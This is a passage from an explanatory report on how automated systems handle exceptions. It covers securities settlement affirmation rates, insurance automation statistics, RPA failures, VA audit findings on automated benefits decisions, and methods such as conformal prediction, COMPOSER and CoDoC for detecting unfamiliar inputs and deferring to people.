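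Many of the figures concern affirmation, the step in which the investor's side formally accepts the broker's confirmation. The rates below come from DTCC's annual report for 2025 and its *Equities by the Numbers* (2026).

| Measure | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed by 9 pm on the trade date, December 2025 | 95.60% | All confirmations sent for affirmation |
| Affirmed automatically by 9 pm after central matching, 2025 | 99.55% | Confirmations in that automatic workflow |
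| Affirmed manually by 9 pm, 2025 | About 89% | Confirmations in the manual workflow |
| Entered by hand, 2025 | Under 0.02% | Allocations sent to the matching service |
| Matched on the same day, April 2026 | 98.39% | Trades in the matching service, Americas |

None of these figures measures the share of trades that needed no human step. The 95.60% includes confirmations that people affirmed by hand. A trade that someone repaired at 5 pm can still count as matched on the same day. The 0.02% covers how allocations arrived, and one that arrived automatically may still have needed correction later.

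The two groups of clients differ, so the gap between 99.55% and 89% does not establish that automating affirmation would solve most of the problem. DTCC attributes the lower rates partly to custodians and investment managers outside the United States, who work in other time zones and would probably be slower with any software. Automatic affirmation also accounted for only 11% of eligible volume in April 2026, while prime brokers, which serve hedge funds and other large investors, affirmed 60%.

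These rates are easy to misread, as the move to next-day settlement shows. On 28 May 2024, the United States cut the time between trade and settlement from two business days to one. DTCC found that 69% of transactions were affirmed by 9 pm on the trade date in December 2023 and 73% in January 2024. After the change, the figure was nearly 95%, according to DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024).

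Much of this apparently large fall in exceptions reflects a new deadline. Under the two-day cycle, firms could affirm a trade until 11:30 the next morning, according to DTCC's *M2i Factsheet*. Many trades still unaffirmed at 9 pm had nothing wrong with them, and people dealt with them in the morning.

Settlement failures barely changed when Wall Street moved to faster settlement, although market participants had expected the failure rate to rise from 2.9% to 4.1%, according to the research firm ValueExchange. Reuters reported in *Failed Wall Street trades rate roughly stable under faster settlement* (2024) that DTCC's rate was 1.90% on 29 May 2024, the first big test of the new system, compared with 1.92% the Friday before. The forecast started from a much higher figure than DTCC's, so the two probably measured different things.

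In April 2026, 2.14% of settlements failed at DTCC's clearing subsidiary and 3.01% at its depository, up slightly from 2.00% and 2.83% in May 2024. The affirmation rate rose by more than 20 percentage points without visibly reducing failures, though earlier affirmation may well have prevented a larger rise.

### Why insurers can report both 7% and 99%

Insurance has no equivalent of the SEC's reports, so vendors' figures are used instead. Stealth Agents' *AI in Insurance Claims Processing Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the straight-through processing rate at 7% for systems that use only rules and at more than 99% for AI agents. Readers could easily conclude from this that AI has automated nearly all claims.

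The 99% applies only to the first notice of loss, when the customer reports what happened and the insurer opens a file. Here, "straight through" means software recorded the claim and sent it to the right queue. Stealth Agents points out that this doesn't mean 99% of claims are resolved without a person. It mainly presents the 7% as the share of claims that rules-only systems take all the way to payment, although one of its tables also gives 7% as the rate for intake.

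A single insurer could report an automation rate of 99% for intake and 7% for whole claims. If it receives 1,000 claims, its software might open 990 files without help but pay only 70 of those claims without an adjuster.

Stealth Agents also lists rates that are closer to whole claims, including 57% at an American travel insurer with 400,000 claims a year, 70% to 90% for basic car claims at leading insurers, and 20% to 35% for complex liability claims. Rates differ so much by type of claim that an insurer could raise its overall rate by selling more car insurance, without changing its software. These figures come from case studies, insurers' disclosures and industry estimates, so they are rough guides at best.

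Health insurers use the term "auto-adjudication rate" for the share of claims that software decides without a person. The rate usually includes automatic denials as well as payments, so it can rise because the software is denying more claims. It is more useful when insurers also report which claims it includes, where the process starts and ends, and how many of the automatic decisions were denials.

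### Less time to repair an exception

The EU will move from two-day to next-day settlement on 11 October 2027, which will cut the time available for repairs by more than half. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2022), an industry body, estimated that the working time between the end of trading and the start of settlement would fall by 83%, from 12 hours to two. Most of the 12 hours fall in the business day between trading and settlement, which the move eliminates.

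The first change is an earlier deadline for paperwork. An investor whose order goes through after 4 pm, or who is more than two time zones from the broker, currently has until noon Central European Time the next day to send the allocation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026) moves that deadline to 11 pm on the trade date. The Commission set a start date of 7 December 2026, although Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted in July that the European Parliament and the Council could still object.

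The old deadline, noon in Paris, fell at 8 pm in Tokyo in winter, so an investor there had a full working day to notice and fix a problem. The new one falls at 7 am, before most offices open. The investor will need night staff, someone in Europe with authority to act, or records that are right the first time. The regulation also requires allocations in a machine-readable format and allows other methods, such as an ordinary email, only during a temporary technical failure.

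In the United States, about 72% of large combined orders reach DTCC's matching service between 4 pm and 7 pm, two to five hours before the 9 pm cut-off. Where only a custodian can affirm the trade, 80% of trades are affirmed by 9 pm and 91% by midnight. At least half of the trades that miss the cut-off are therefore affirmed within the next three hours.

Some problems don't appear until the settlement date, when a firm can reject an unaffirmed delivery, usually because it doesn't recognise the trade. According to DTCC's *CTM Trade Affirm Factsheet* (2023), these rejections tend to arrive late in the day, when the other side has little time to respond.

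Less time also means more staff for the same number of exceptions. If a firm has 120 exceptions a day and each takes six minutes to repair, it has 12 hours of work. One person could finish it in the 12 hours that AFME estimated for the old cycle. Finishing it in two hours would take six people, all available at the same time in the evening.

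## Why do rule-based systems process cases they should have passed on?

A rule-based system passes a case to a person only if a rule written in advance requires it, so the people writing the rules have to foresee the exception, or at least write a condition that the exception happens to break. Office robots are the simplest example of this problem, and audits of veterans' benefits in the United States show how much it can matter.

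### How software robots sort their failures

UiPath, which sells robotic process automation (RPA) software, divides a robot's failures into two types. An application exception, or system exception, is a technical fault. A business exception occurs when data the robot needs are missing or incomplete.

In UiPath's example, a robot copies employees' phone numbers from a database into a financial application. If the application freezes, the robot can't find the field for the number and reports an application exception. Retrying makes sense because the application may recover. If a number lacks a digit, the application rejects it and the robot reports a business exception. A retry would fail the same way, so by default the software doesn't attempt one, and a person may have to correct the number. ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* describes the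 same two types of exception.

Now suppose that the database contains a complete phone number that belongs to a different employee.

| Problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The application has frozen | Tries again |
| The number lacks a digit | Reports a business exception |
| The number is complete but belongs to someone else | Enters it and moves on |

The wrong number breaks no rule, so the robot treats it as routine. To catch it, the developer would have to add a check, such as comparing the number with the one on the employee's latest personnel form.

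The developer also decides which type of exception the robot reports. If the robot reports a missing digit as an application exception, it may retry the case several times before anyone learns of the problem.

### Why recording the usual steps leaves exceptions out

The "happy path" recordings that Laakmann and colleagues warn about capture what an employee clicks and types, but not what she checks. For example, an employee entering a supplier's invoice might check that the currency is dollars before typing the amount. The recording contains only the typing, so when an invoice for 50,000 yen arrives, the robot enters $50,000.

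Asking employees how they work helps only partly. For *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024) interviewed six consultants who had worked on RPA projects. The consultants reported that companies rarely had written descriptions of their processes, and two said that employees often seemed to understand little of what they were doing. The consultants also said that changes to applications and source data often caused trouble. A redesigned screen will often stop a robot, which at least alerts someone, but the robot will keep processing invoices if a supplier starts billing in yen.

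Development time is another reason to leave exceptions out. The consultancy EY's paper *Get ready for robots* (2016) recommends that companies start by automating the lowest-value 70% of a process and leave the rest to people. It estimates that a simple automation takes two to four weeks, and that automating the remaining 30% can double that, often because the exception handling is complicated.

This is sensible advice about cost, but someone still has to write the rule for recognising when a case needs a person. It is easy to postpone because the robot works without it in a demonstration. A later article by EY mentions an investment bank whose robot for emailing trade confirmations was "dangling" because the address fields were empty.

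### Do 30 to 50% of RPA projects fail?

Articles about RPA often repeat that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The claim goes back at least to a 2016 paper in which EY, a consultancy, wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. EY didn't say how many projects it had seen or define failure. It also said that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw more failures than most.

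The figure became more authoritative as people repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed it to "an EY study". An academic paper, *A framework for implementing robotic process automation*, gave an estimate of up to 50%, citing a 2019 paper by Huang and Vasarhelyi. Kraus and colleagues then cited the framework for "around 50%". The software vendor Fortra puts the share of projects that fail to meet expectations at 30 to 40% on one page and 60 to 70% on another. None of these statements comes with a count of projects.

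Even an accurate figure might have little to do with exceptions. EY's list of common mistakes includes starting without a business case and letting employees drift into other work, so the expected savings never appear. A robot could fail for these reasons even if it handled every case correctly, and a robot that succeeds could still be paying invoices it should have passed on.

In *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, Průcha (2023) found that the share of cases a robot processed successfully ranged from 5% to 100% across 12 automated processes, ten of them in banking. Průcha describes most of these robots as problematic and only recently in use, so they don't represent robots in general. A case in which the robot enters the wrong phone number without raising an error would presumably also count as successful.

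### A burial benefit without a rule

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) helps survivors pay for a veteran's burial, the plot, and transporting the body. Since April 2020, software has decided many of these claims. It extracts data from the application and documents such as the death certificate, then applies rules to produce a decision and a letter. It can't check an itemised funeral bill, so it should pass any possible transport claim to an employee.

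By November 2024, the system had 98 reasons for sending a claim to a person, but for seven months in 2023 it was missing one it needed. A law that took effect on 5 January 2023 extended transport payments to many veterans buried outside national and other veterans' cemeteries. The office in charge had requested a software update in August 2022, but neither the office nor the department's lawyers had noticed how far the law widened eligibility. The lawyers pointed this out in March 2023, and the new rule went live in August. Until then, the software could deny a valid transport claim without anyone looking at the bill.

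One surviving spouse applied in June 2023 and enclosed an itemised bill. The software correctly paid the burial and plot allowances but denied the transport claim. Staff corrected the mistake in September and paid the spouse $655.

The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) audits its work independently. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) covers a random sample of 150 claims that the software completed between January 2023 and March 2024. From these, the auditors estimated that 83% of about 12,500 claims contained an error and that the software had mishandled transport in 79%. The transport errors were of three kinds, and some claims had more than one:

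| Transport error | Estimated claims | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly denied the payment, and staff later corrected it | 4,000 | 32% |
| The claimant never received the payment | 1,300 | 11% |
| The letter contained no decision on transport | 4,700 | 38% |

Most of these errors did not leave a family short of money in the end. About 2,000 claims, or 16%, led to underpayments, which totalled $1.9 million. The sample included only eligible claimants with a funeral bill on file, so the rates don't apply to every automated burial claim. The software did much better with the benefits it had rules for, handling the burial allowance correctly in 90% of claims and the plot allowance in 95%.

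As a quicker fix, the department could have introduced a temporary rule as soon as the law took effect, sending every claim with a possible transport cost to an employee until the department understood the change. Instead, staff had to recheck about 5,600 completed claims, which took until February 2024.

In another group of claims, the form and the bill disagreed. One spouse answered "no" to the form's question about transport expenses but enclosed a bill that included $735 for them. As in the refrigerator claim, the decisive fact was in an attached document. The software relied on the form, and nobody reviewed the bill.

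The policy was also unclear in this case. One part of the department's manual allowed staff to treat such a bill as a claim for transport, while another told them to deny it. Staff and managers at the processing centre gave the auditors conflicting answers about what they would do. The auditors estimated that this affected about 900 claims worth $476,000. The department disputed that these were errors under the policy at the time, but later rewrote the manual. VA OIG had closed both of its recommendations by September 2025.

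A programmer can't write a correct rule for a question that the organisation hasn't settled, but can write one that detects the disagreement and sends the claim to a person. The department has since requested such a rule for conflicts between the form and the bill.

### Faulty letters and wrong payments

The department also automates Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software can grant a claim by itself, but it sends any claim it can't grant to an employee. This is the one-sided automation described in the previous section.

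VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 grants from September 2023 to August 2024. It estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. The deficiencies differed greatly in importance:

| Deficiency | Estimated decisions, out of about 8,100 |
|---|---|
| Failed to list the evidence properly | At least 8,000 |
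| Lacked the long explanation that the manual then required | At least 7,900 |
| Left findings in the survivor's favour out of the letter | At least 7,000 |
| Listed conditions in the wrong order on an internal sheet | About 6,500 |
| Led to an improper payment | At least 190 |

The auditors found that the available evidence supported most of the grants, although some press coverage, such as WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), gives the impression that nearly every family received the wrong answer. The deficiencies still matter, because a survivor can't tell from a vague letter which documents the department considered, and findings in the survivor's favour generally bind officials who decide later claims.

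Error rates close to 100% are typical of a faulty rule, because a faulty template repeats the same omission in every letter, while an employee would forget to list a document only in some. None of the 160 decisions in the sample listed the evidence properly. An analyst had reported this problem in April 2020, and the office in charge closed the report that month without changing the software.

The improper payments are closer to missed exceptions. In one case, a veteran had high blood pressure that the department had linked to military service, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, as the cause of death. The software treated the death as service-related. Nieberg (2026) reports in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* that it approved payments of $22,692 within two days, although linking the two conditions would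 have required a medical opinion. A rule that looks for the word "hypertension" would make this mistake, though the real rule may have been more complicated.

The auditors reported, as a cautious minimum, that 2% of decisions led to improper payments worth $2.7 million, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Nine of the 160 sampled decisions had such errors, but the auditors had deliberately drawn half the sample from deaths involving high blood pressure, which accounted for only about 12% of all grants. After correcting for this, their best estimate was about 5% of decisions and $6.7 million, with wide margins of error.

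Nieberg notes that the investigators found no wrongful denials. They couldn't have, because they examined only grants.

The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the VA that runs the programme, accepted only part of the recommendation to fix the automation. It agreed to improve the letters, with a target of October 2026. But it maintained that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, argued that the law set no minimum number of favourable findings, and questioned how the auditors had handled the high blood pressure cases. VA OIG replied that the agency's own quality staff had agreed with the auditors' error findings. In July 2026, VA OIG left the recommendation to fix the automation open and closed its other two, which concerned the weaker quality checklist for automated claims and a legal principle against end-to-end automation. Later sections cover both topics.

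### When a person makes the final decision

Involving a person in every claim doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In December 2021, the department began using software to prepare claims from veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. The software compiled blood pressure readings and medications from medical records into a summary sheet, and an employee decided the claim.

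VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) reviewed 60 of the project's first 183 claims. It found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the 60 summary sheets and wrong decisions by employees on 16 of the claims. The auditors attributed the wrong decisions mainly to project guidance that differed from the department's manual, so better software would probably not have prevented all of them.

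One sheet listed a blood pressure reading from 1 January 1902, although the veteran was born in 1959. It also mislabeled several oxygen levels as blood pressure readings. A simple rule comparing each reading's date with the veteran's date of birth would have caught the date error.

Missing readings are harder to notice. Another sheet contained two readings from the same day, one of which was high enough to raise the rating. The medical records contained a third reading from that day, which was too low. The rating depends on the most common reading, so the evidence didn't support an increase. The employee seems to have relied on the sheet's two readings and granted the increase.

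The sheets carried a warning that employees still had to check other records. Employees told the auditors that relying on the sheets alone was risky, and that the sheets were less useful than expected because their contents had to be verified. The sheets saved little time when employees did these checks, and employees who skipped them could miss the exception.

An internal review of many of the same sheets reported 100% accuracy. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined.

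### When the rule makes a false assumption

The software that handled the burial claims lacked a rule. A system can also have a rule that assumes something true of most people but badly wrong for others. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, averaged people's income over time and applied the average even to those with irregular earnings.

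Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. She claims benefits only in the second half and truthfully reports no income in each of its 13 fortnights. Spread over all 26 fortnights, her income averages $1,000, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $200, the software calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

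No check on the data would catch this, because her annual income, her fortnightly reports and the arithmetic are all correct. The mistake is to assume that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The gap between her reports and the average could mean that she hid income, but it could equally mean that her earnings were irregular, which is a reason for someone to check her payslips before the government demands any money.

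The opposite failure is to stop every case because of one. In August 2023, a single unusual flight plan stopped the UK air traffic system that processed flight plans automatically, disrupting flights whose plans had nothing wrong with them. Stopping can be right for safety software when bad data may have affected something else. But if the problem lies in one plan, stopping everything turns thousands of ordinary plans into exceptions too. An identical backup system doesn't help, because it will stop at the same plan.

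### Setting one case aside

It is usually better to set the exceptional case aside and continue with the rest. Messaging software, which passes tasks between programs, works this way. Particular Software, which makes such software, warns that a message that can't be processed will block valid messages in the queue unless the system moves it aside. Its product sends the message to a separate error queue with details of what went wrong. A developer investigates, fixes the cause, and returns the message to its original queue.

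A benefits office could do the same, but a caseworker would often need to review the error queue. If a claim failed because a document was missing, rerunning it would not help until someone obtained the document.

Sometimes only part of a case has to wait. The burial software can pay the burial and plot allowances and send just the transport claim to an employee. The family then receives most of the money quickly, and the employee has only one question to answer.

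Setting a case aside is safe only if other cases don't depend on it. Suppose a customer changes her bank details and the software can't process the change. If it sets the change aside and carries on, her next payment will go to the old account. The workflow should therefore hold her payments too, while continuing with everyone else's. Each case set aside also needs an owner and a deadline, because it may be urgent. A flight plan, for example, may be for an aircraft due to take off in an hour.

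When many cases fail at once, they probably share a cause, such as a frozen application or a redesigned form. Suppose about 4 in every 200 claims normally fail and go to the error queue. If 40 in 200 do, it is better to pause the workflow and find the cause than to give employees hundreds of separate claims with the same fault.

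## How can a statistical model recognise an input it was not trained for?

A rule-based system can stop when a case breaks one of its rules, but a statistical model usually has no such rules. Designers therefore have to add a way to recognise unfamiliar input, and no single method does this reliably.

### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

Suppose a pet insurer covers only cats and dogs, and its software works out the species from the weight on the vet's invoice. Real software would use much more information, but one number is enough to show the problem. The software has learned from past invoices that an 8 kg animal is equally likely to be either species, and that heavier animals are more likely to be dogs:

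probability of a dog = 1 / (1 + e^(−(weight − 8)/2))

| Animal on the invoice | Software's answer | Close call for the software? | Unlike the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg cat | 92% cat | No | No |
| 7 kg dog | 62% cat | Yes | No |
| 0.4 kg parrot | 98% cat | No | Yes |
| 8 kg tortoise | 50% cat | Yes | Yes |

If the escalation threshold is 90%, the small dog goes to a person, as it should. The tortoise does too, but only because it happens to weigh 8 kg. The workflow accepts the parrot as a cat and doesn't send it to a person.

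The software gives the parrot such a high probability of being a cat because it must divide 100% between "cat" and "dog", which leaves nothing for "neither". It has also learned only what separates cats from dogs, and a weight of 0.4 kg is well on the cat side. It would likewise classify a 500 kg horse as a dog with a probability of almost 100%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that an image classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. They argue that doubt about which label fits is different from doubt about whether any label fits, and that small changes to the classifier won't turn a measure of the first into a measure of the second.

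### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means letting the software decide only the cases in which its confidence, or some other signal, is high enough. The rest go to people. Lowering the cut-off increases the share of cases the software handles, known as coverage, and usually its error rate as well. With 1,000 invoices ranked from most to least confident, the results might be:

| Coverage | Invoices handled | Errors among them | Error rate |
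|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 80% | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the curve of error against coverage. If the confidence score were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 10%. If the score ranked every error last, the curve would stay at zero until 90% coverage. The insurer should choose a point on the curve based on the costs of errors and reviews.

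A better signal lets software handle more cases at the same quality. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) compared two ways of deciding which chest X-rays to leave to doctors when checking for fluid around the lungs. Both methods scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed and false findings, but one deferred 36% of patients to doctors and the other 69%.

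The curve describes only the kinds of case in the test. Suppose 50 parrot invoices also arrive, and 40 of them get confidence scores as high as those in the top half of the table. The software would then handle 540 invoices at that cut-off and get 45 wrong, an error rate of 8.3% instead of 1%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers usually test familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a working system receives them mixed together.

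### Predicted probability

The simplest signal is the probability that the software gives to its chosen label. The software already computes it, and it is often hard to beat at finding ordinary mistakes, such as the 7 kg dog. It works much less well when conditions change. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) notes that a model trained on clear daytime images may misclassify a foggy or night-time scene with the same high confidence as before.

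Calibration doesn't solve this. The insurer can calibrate its software only on past invoices for cats and dogs, so the calibrated figure is of little use for parrots.

### Disagreement among models or repeated samples

A second approach is to train several models on the same data, starting from different random settings, and send a case to a human when they disagree. A variant that needs less computation runs one model several times with some randomness in it. Designers hope the models will agree on familiar cases, where the training data left little room for different answers, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

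Suppose the insurer trains five models, whose dividing lines between cats and dogs fall between 7 and 9 kg. For an ordinary 8 kg animal, their estimates of the probability of a dog range from 38% to 62%, so the invoice goes to a person. But because all five models rely on weight, they agree about the parrot, each giving a probability of at least 96% that it is a cat.

Models that use different evidence may do better, because one that reads the names of the medicines might disagree with one that uses weight. But Li and colleagues conclude that combining models still does not address whether an input comes from outside the training data. The next section covers repeated answers and self-assessment in language models.

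### Distance from the training examples

The insurer could instead measure how far a new invoice lies from past ones. If insured cats weigh 4.5 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the parrot is about four standard deviations below the average cat. It is even further below the average dog in kilograms, so the software can flag it as unlike both. With many features, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how features vary together.

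Measuring distance catches the parrot but not a 4.5 kg rabbit, which weighs as much as the average cat. Distance can only reveal differences in features that the software measures, and training does not push a classifier to learn features that don't help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. When they compared a dog with an image from a familiar class, the distance measure rated the dog as more unusual only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

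Researchers also tested whether a better distance measure could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For several large image classifiers, they trained a separate detector on examples of both, although a real system would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even this detector could not fully separate the two in the harder sets, so the classifiers' features lacked some of the necessary information.

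Extra features can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If the insurer adds the clinic's address, the length of the invoice and 50 other details, ordinary variation in these may hide the one detail that matters. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others.

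The measure can also flag too many inputs, as it did in the Columbia River study, where it flagged every day at every new station.

### Which signals hold up?

The best signal depends on the kind of error. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many signals on image classifiers of two main designs, grouping the unfamiliar images by their distance from the training data. For ordinary misclassifications, simple scores based on probability did best with both designs.

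For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the model's design. With the older design, a convolutional network, scores based on the margin between labels did best when the images were close to the training data. Distance and other geometric measures became more competitive as the images grew less similar to that data. With the newer design, a vision transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features the patterns in the training data did not explain.

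Choosing a more accurate classifier may not make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 image classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods, and found that accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar ones could be detected. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that none of the 21 detection methods in that study was best for every training method.

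One proposed method measures how a trained classifier arranges its classes internally and uses this to pick a shortlist of suitable signals, without needing any unfamiliar images. On a new network design, the gap between the best signal on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This is promising, but the comparison uses only the best signal on the shortlist, and an organisation would still have to work out which one that was.

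Another recent proposal is to monitor the classifier's internal calculations as an image passes through its layers. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* adds only about 5% to the size of a common image classifier. The researchers trained it on failures they created by rotating images, shifting them and adding noise, so it may recognise these kinds of failure better than others.

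All of these tests used images that researchers already knew to be familiar or unfamiliar, but a working system doesn't have that information about its inputs. It would probably be sensible to use predicted probability to find close calls and a separate distance check to find strange inputs, and to test both on real cases from outside the training data. Simple rules are also useful. If the invoice has a species field, checking that it contains "cat" or "dog" would catch the parrot more reliably than any of these signals.

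### Conformal prediction

Each of these signals needs a cut-off. Conformal prediction sets one using past cases with known answers and gives a guarantee about how often the right answer will be left out.

Suppose an insurer's software estimates the probability that a power cut, a breakdown or an open door spoiled a customer's food. The insurer uses 99 past claims as calibration cases. It kept these claims out of the training data, and adjusters established the cause of each one. Each claim's score is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the true cause, so a higher score means a worse answer. If the software gave the true cause a probability of 85%, the score is 0.15.

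The insurer then sorts the scores. For a 10% error target, it uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.60. For each new claim, the software keeps every cause with a score of 0.60 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 40%.

| Claim | Power cut | Breakdown | Open door | Causes kept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
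| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Power cut | Software |
| B | 48% | 45% | 7% | Power cut, breakdown | A person |
| C | 38% | 34% | 28% | None | A person |

If the new claim comes from the same mix of claims as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off and the software keeps the true cause. This guarantees that the true cause is missing at most 10% of the time, however good or bad the software is, although poor software keeps more causes and sends more claims to people.

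*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will survive their hospital stay. If the model can't rule out either outcome, it flags the patient for a clinician to review.

The 10% target covers all claims, including those that go to people. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims keep a single cause, and the other 200 keep several, always including the right one. If the software leaves out the true cause in 100 claims, all 100 errors are among the 800 it handles alone, an error rate of 12.5%. If only 500 claims kept a single cause, that rate could be as high as 20%.

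An insurer that wants at most 10% of its automatic decisions to be wrong therefore has to measure the error rate on those decisions separately. That rate could also be lower than 10%, because a claim with no remaining cause counts as an error under the guarantee but goes to a person.

The software can also meet the target while handling one group of claims badly, because the target only limits an average. It might not stop the refrigerator claim either, because if it overlooks the repair invoice, it would probably keep "power cut" as the only cause. The guarantee limits the number of such errors if they are as common as they were among the calibration cases, but it doesn't help find them.

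### When the guarantee fails

The argument about order depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the insurer starts covering restaurants, whose claims are much harder for the software, and 30% of these claims have scores above the old cut-off. The true cause is then missing from those claims. If restaurants make up a quarter of all claims, the overall rate of missing causes rises from 10% to 15%.

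The results may look normal, because the software may still keep exactly one cause for most restaurant claims and process them automatically. The insurer will notice only if it checks some of the answers, or if a separate test shows that the new claims look different. It can then choose a new cut-off using recent claims, but this takes time because someone has to establish the true cause of each one.

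### COMPOSER: a sepsis model that can decline to predict

Conformal prediction can also test whether a case resembles those a model was trained on. COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, applies this test as it predicts sepsis, which is easier to treat when doctors catch it early. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained and tested the model on the records of 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in two American hospital systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021).

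Each hour, COMPOSER compares a patient's record with two sets of trusted examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the percentage of examples that are at least as unusual as the new record. If either percentage is above 5%, COMPOSER calculates a risk of sepsis. If both are below 5%, it labels the record "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. This would happen if each set had 1,000 examples and only 30 in the first (3%) and 12 in the second (1.2%) were at least as unusual as the new record.

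The model withheld a prediction for roughly 20% of the hourly records of patients without sepsis and 8% of those with it. Because it runs again every hour, few patients with sepsis went entirely without a prediction (1.1% in the median patient group).

COMPOSER also produced far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, although most of its alarms were still false. In intensive care at the second hospital system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for the simpler network. In a 20-bed unit, that would be fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving old measurements less weight, so declining to predict may not explain the whole difference.

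Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one at low risk. This is a serious gap, because declining to predict is different from escalating. If the screen shows no alarm in either case, a nurse may take both as reassurance. The researchers suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data could lead to a recommendation for more laboratory tests. A rising rate of indeterminate cases could also prompt the hospital to update the model.

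Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two San Diego emergency departments that began using COMPOSER to alert nurses. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the change with 1,152 in the five months after it. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, a difference of about 22 deaths.

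The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study had no comparison group over the same months, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study also tested the alert as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the ability to decline made any difference.

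*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that sends some uncertain cases to a language model. When COMPOSER's risk score falls within a range where it is least informative, the language model compares sepsis with other conditions that can look similar, such as heart failure and influenza.

### CoDoC: deciding whether to trust the software or the clinician

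Google's CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that works with an existing medical AI system without changing it. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis. From these, it learns whether the AI or the clinician tends to be more accurate at each score. For example, it might accept the AI's answer when the score for cancer is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and leave the cases in between to a clinician.

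Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC on past breast scans from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers normally examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. When it could defer to this full process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while finding about as many cancers. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

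CoDoC can help only if clinicians are better than the AI at some range of the AI's scores. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial AI systems. For the two strongest, it could barely improve on the AI alone even when it learned from the test answers themselves. An organisation can check on past cases whether deferral could help before it pays for a deferral system.

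CoDoC works from the AI's score and not the image, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary scan from an unfamiliar one, such as a scan from a faulty machine, if both score 0.02. It can adapt to a different population, however. The breast-scan AI was less accurate at an American screening centre it had not been trained for, but after CoDoC learned from local cases, the combination did better than either the AI or the centre's radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases.

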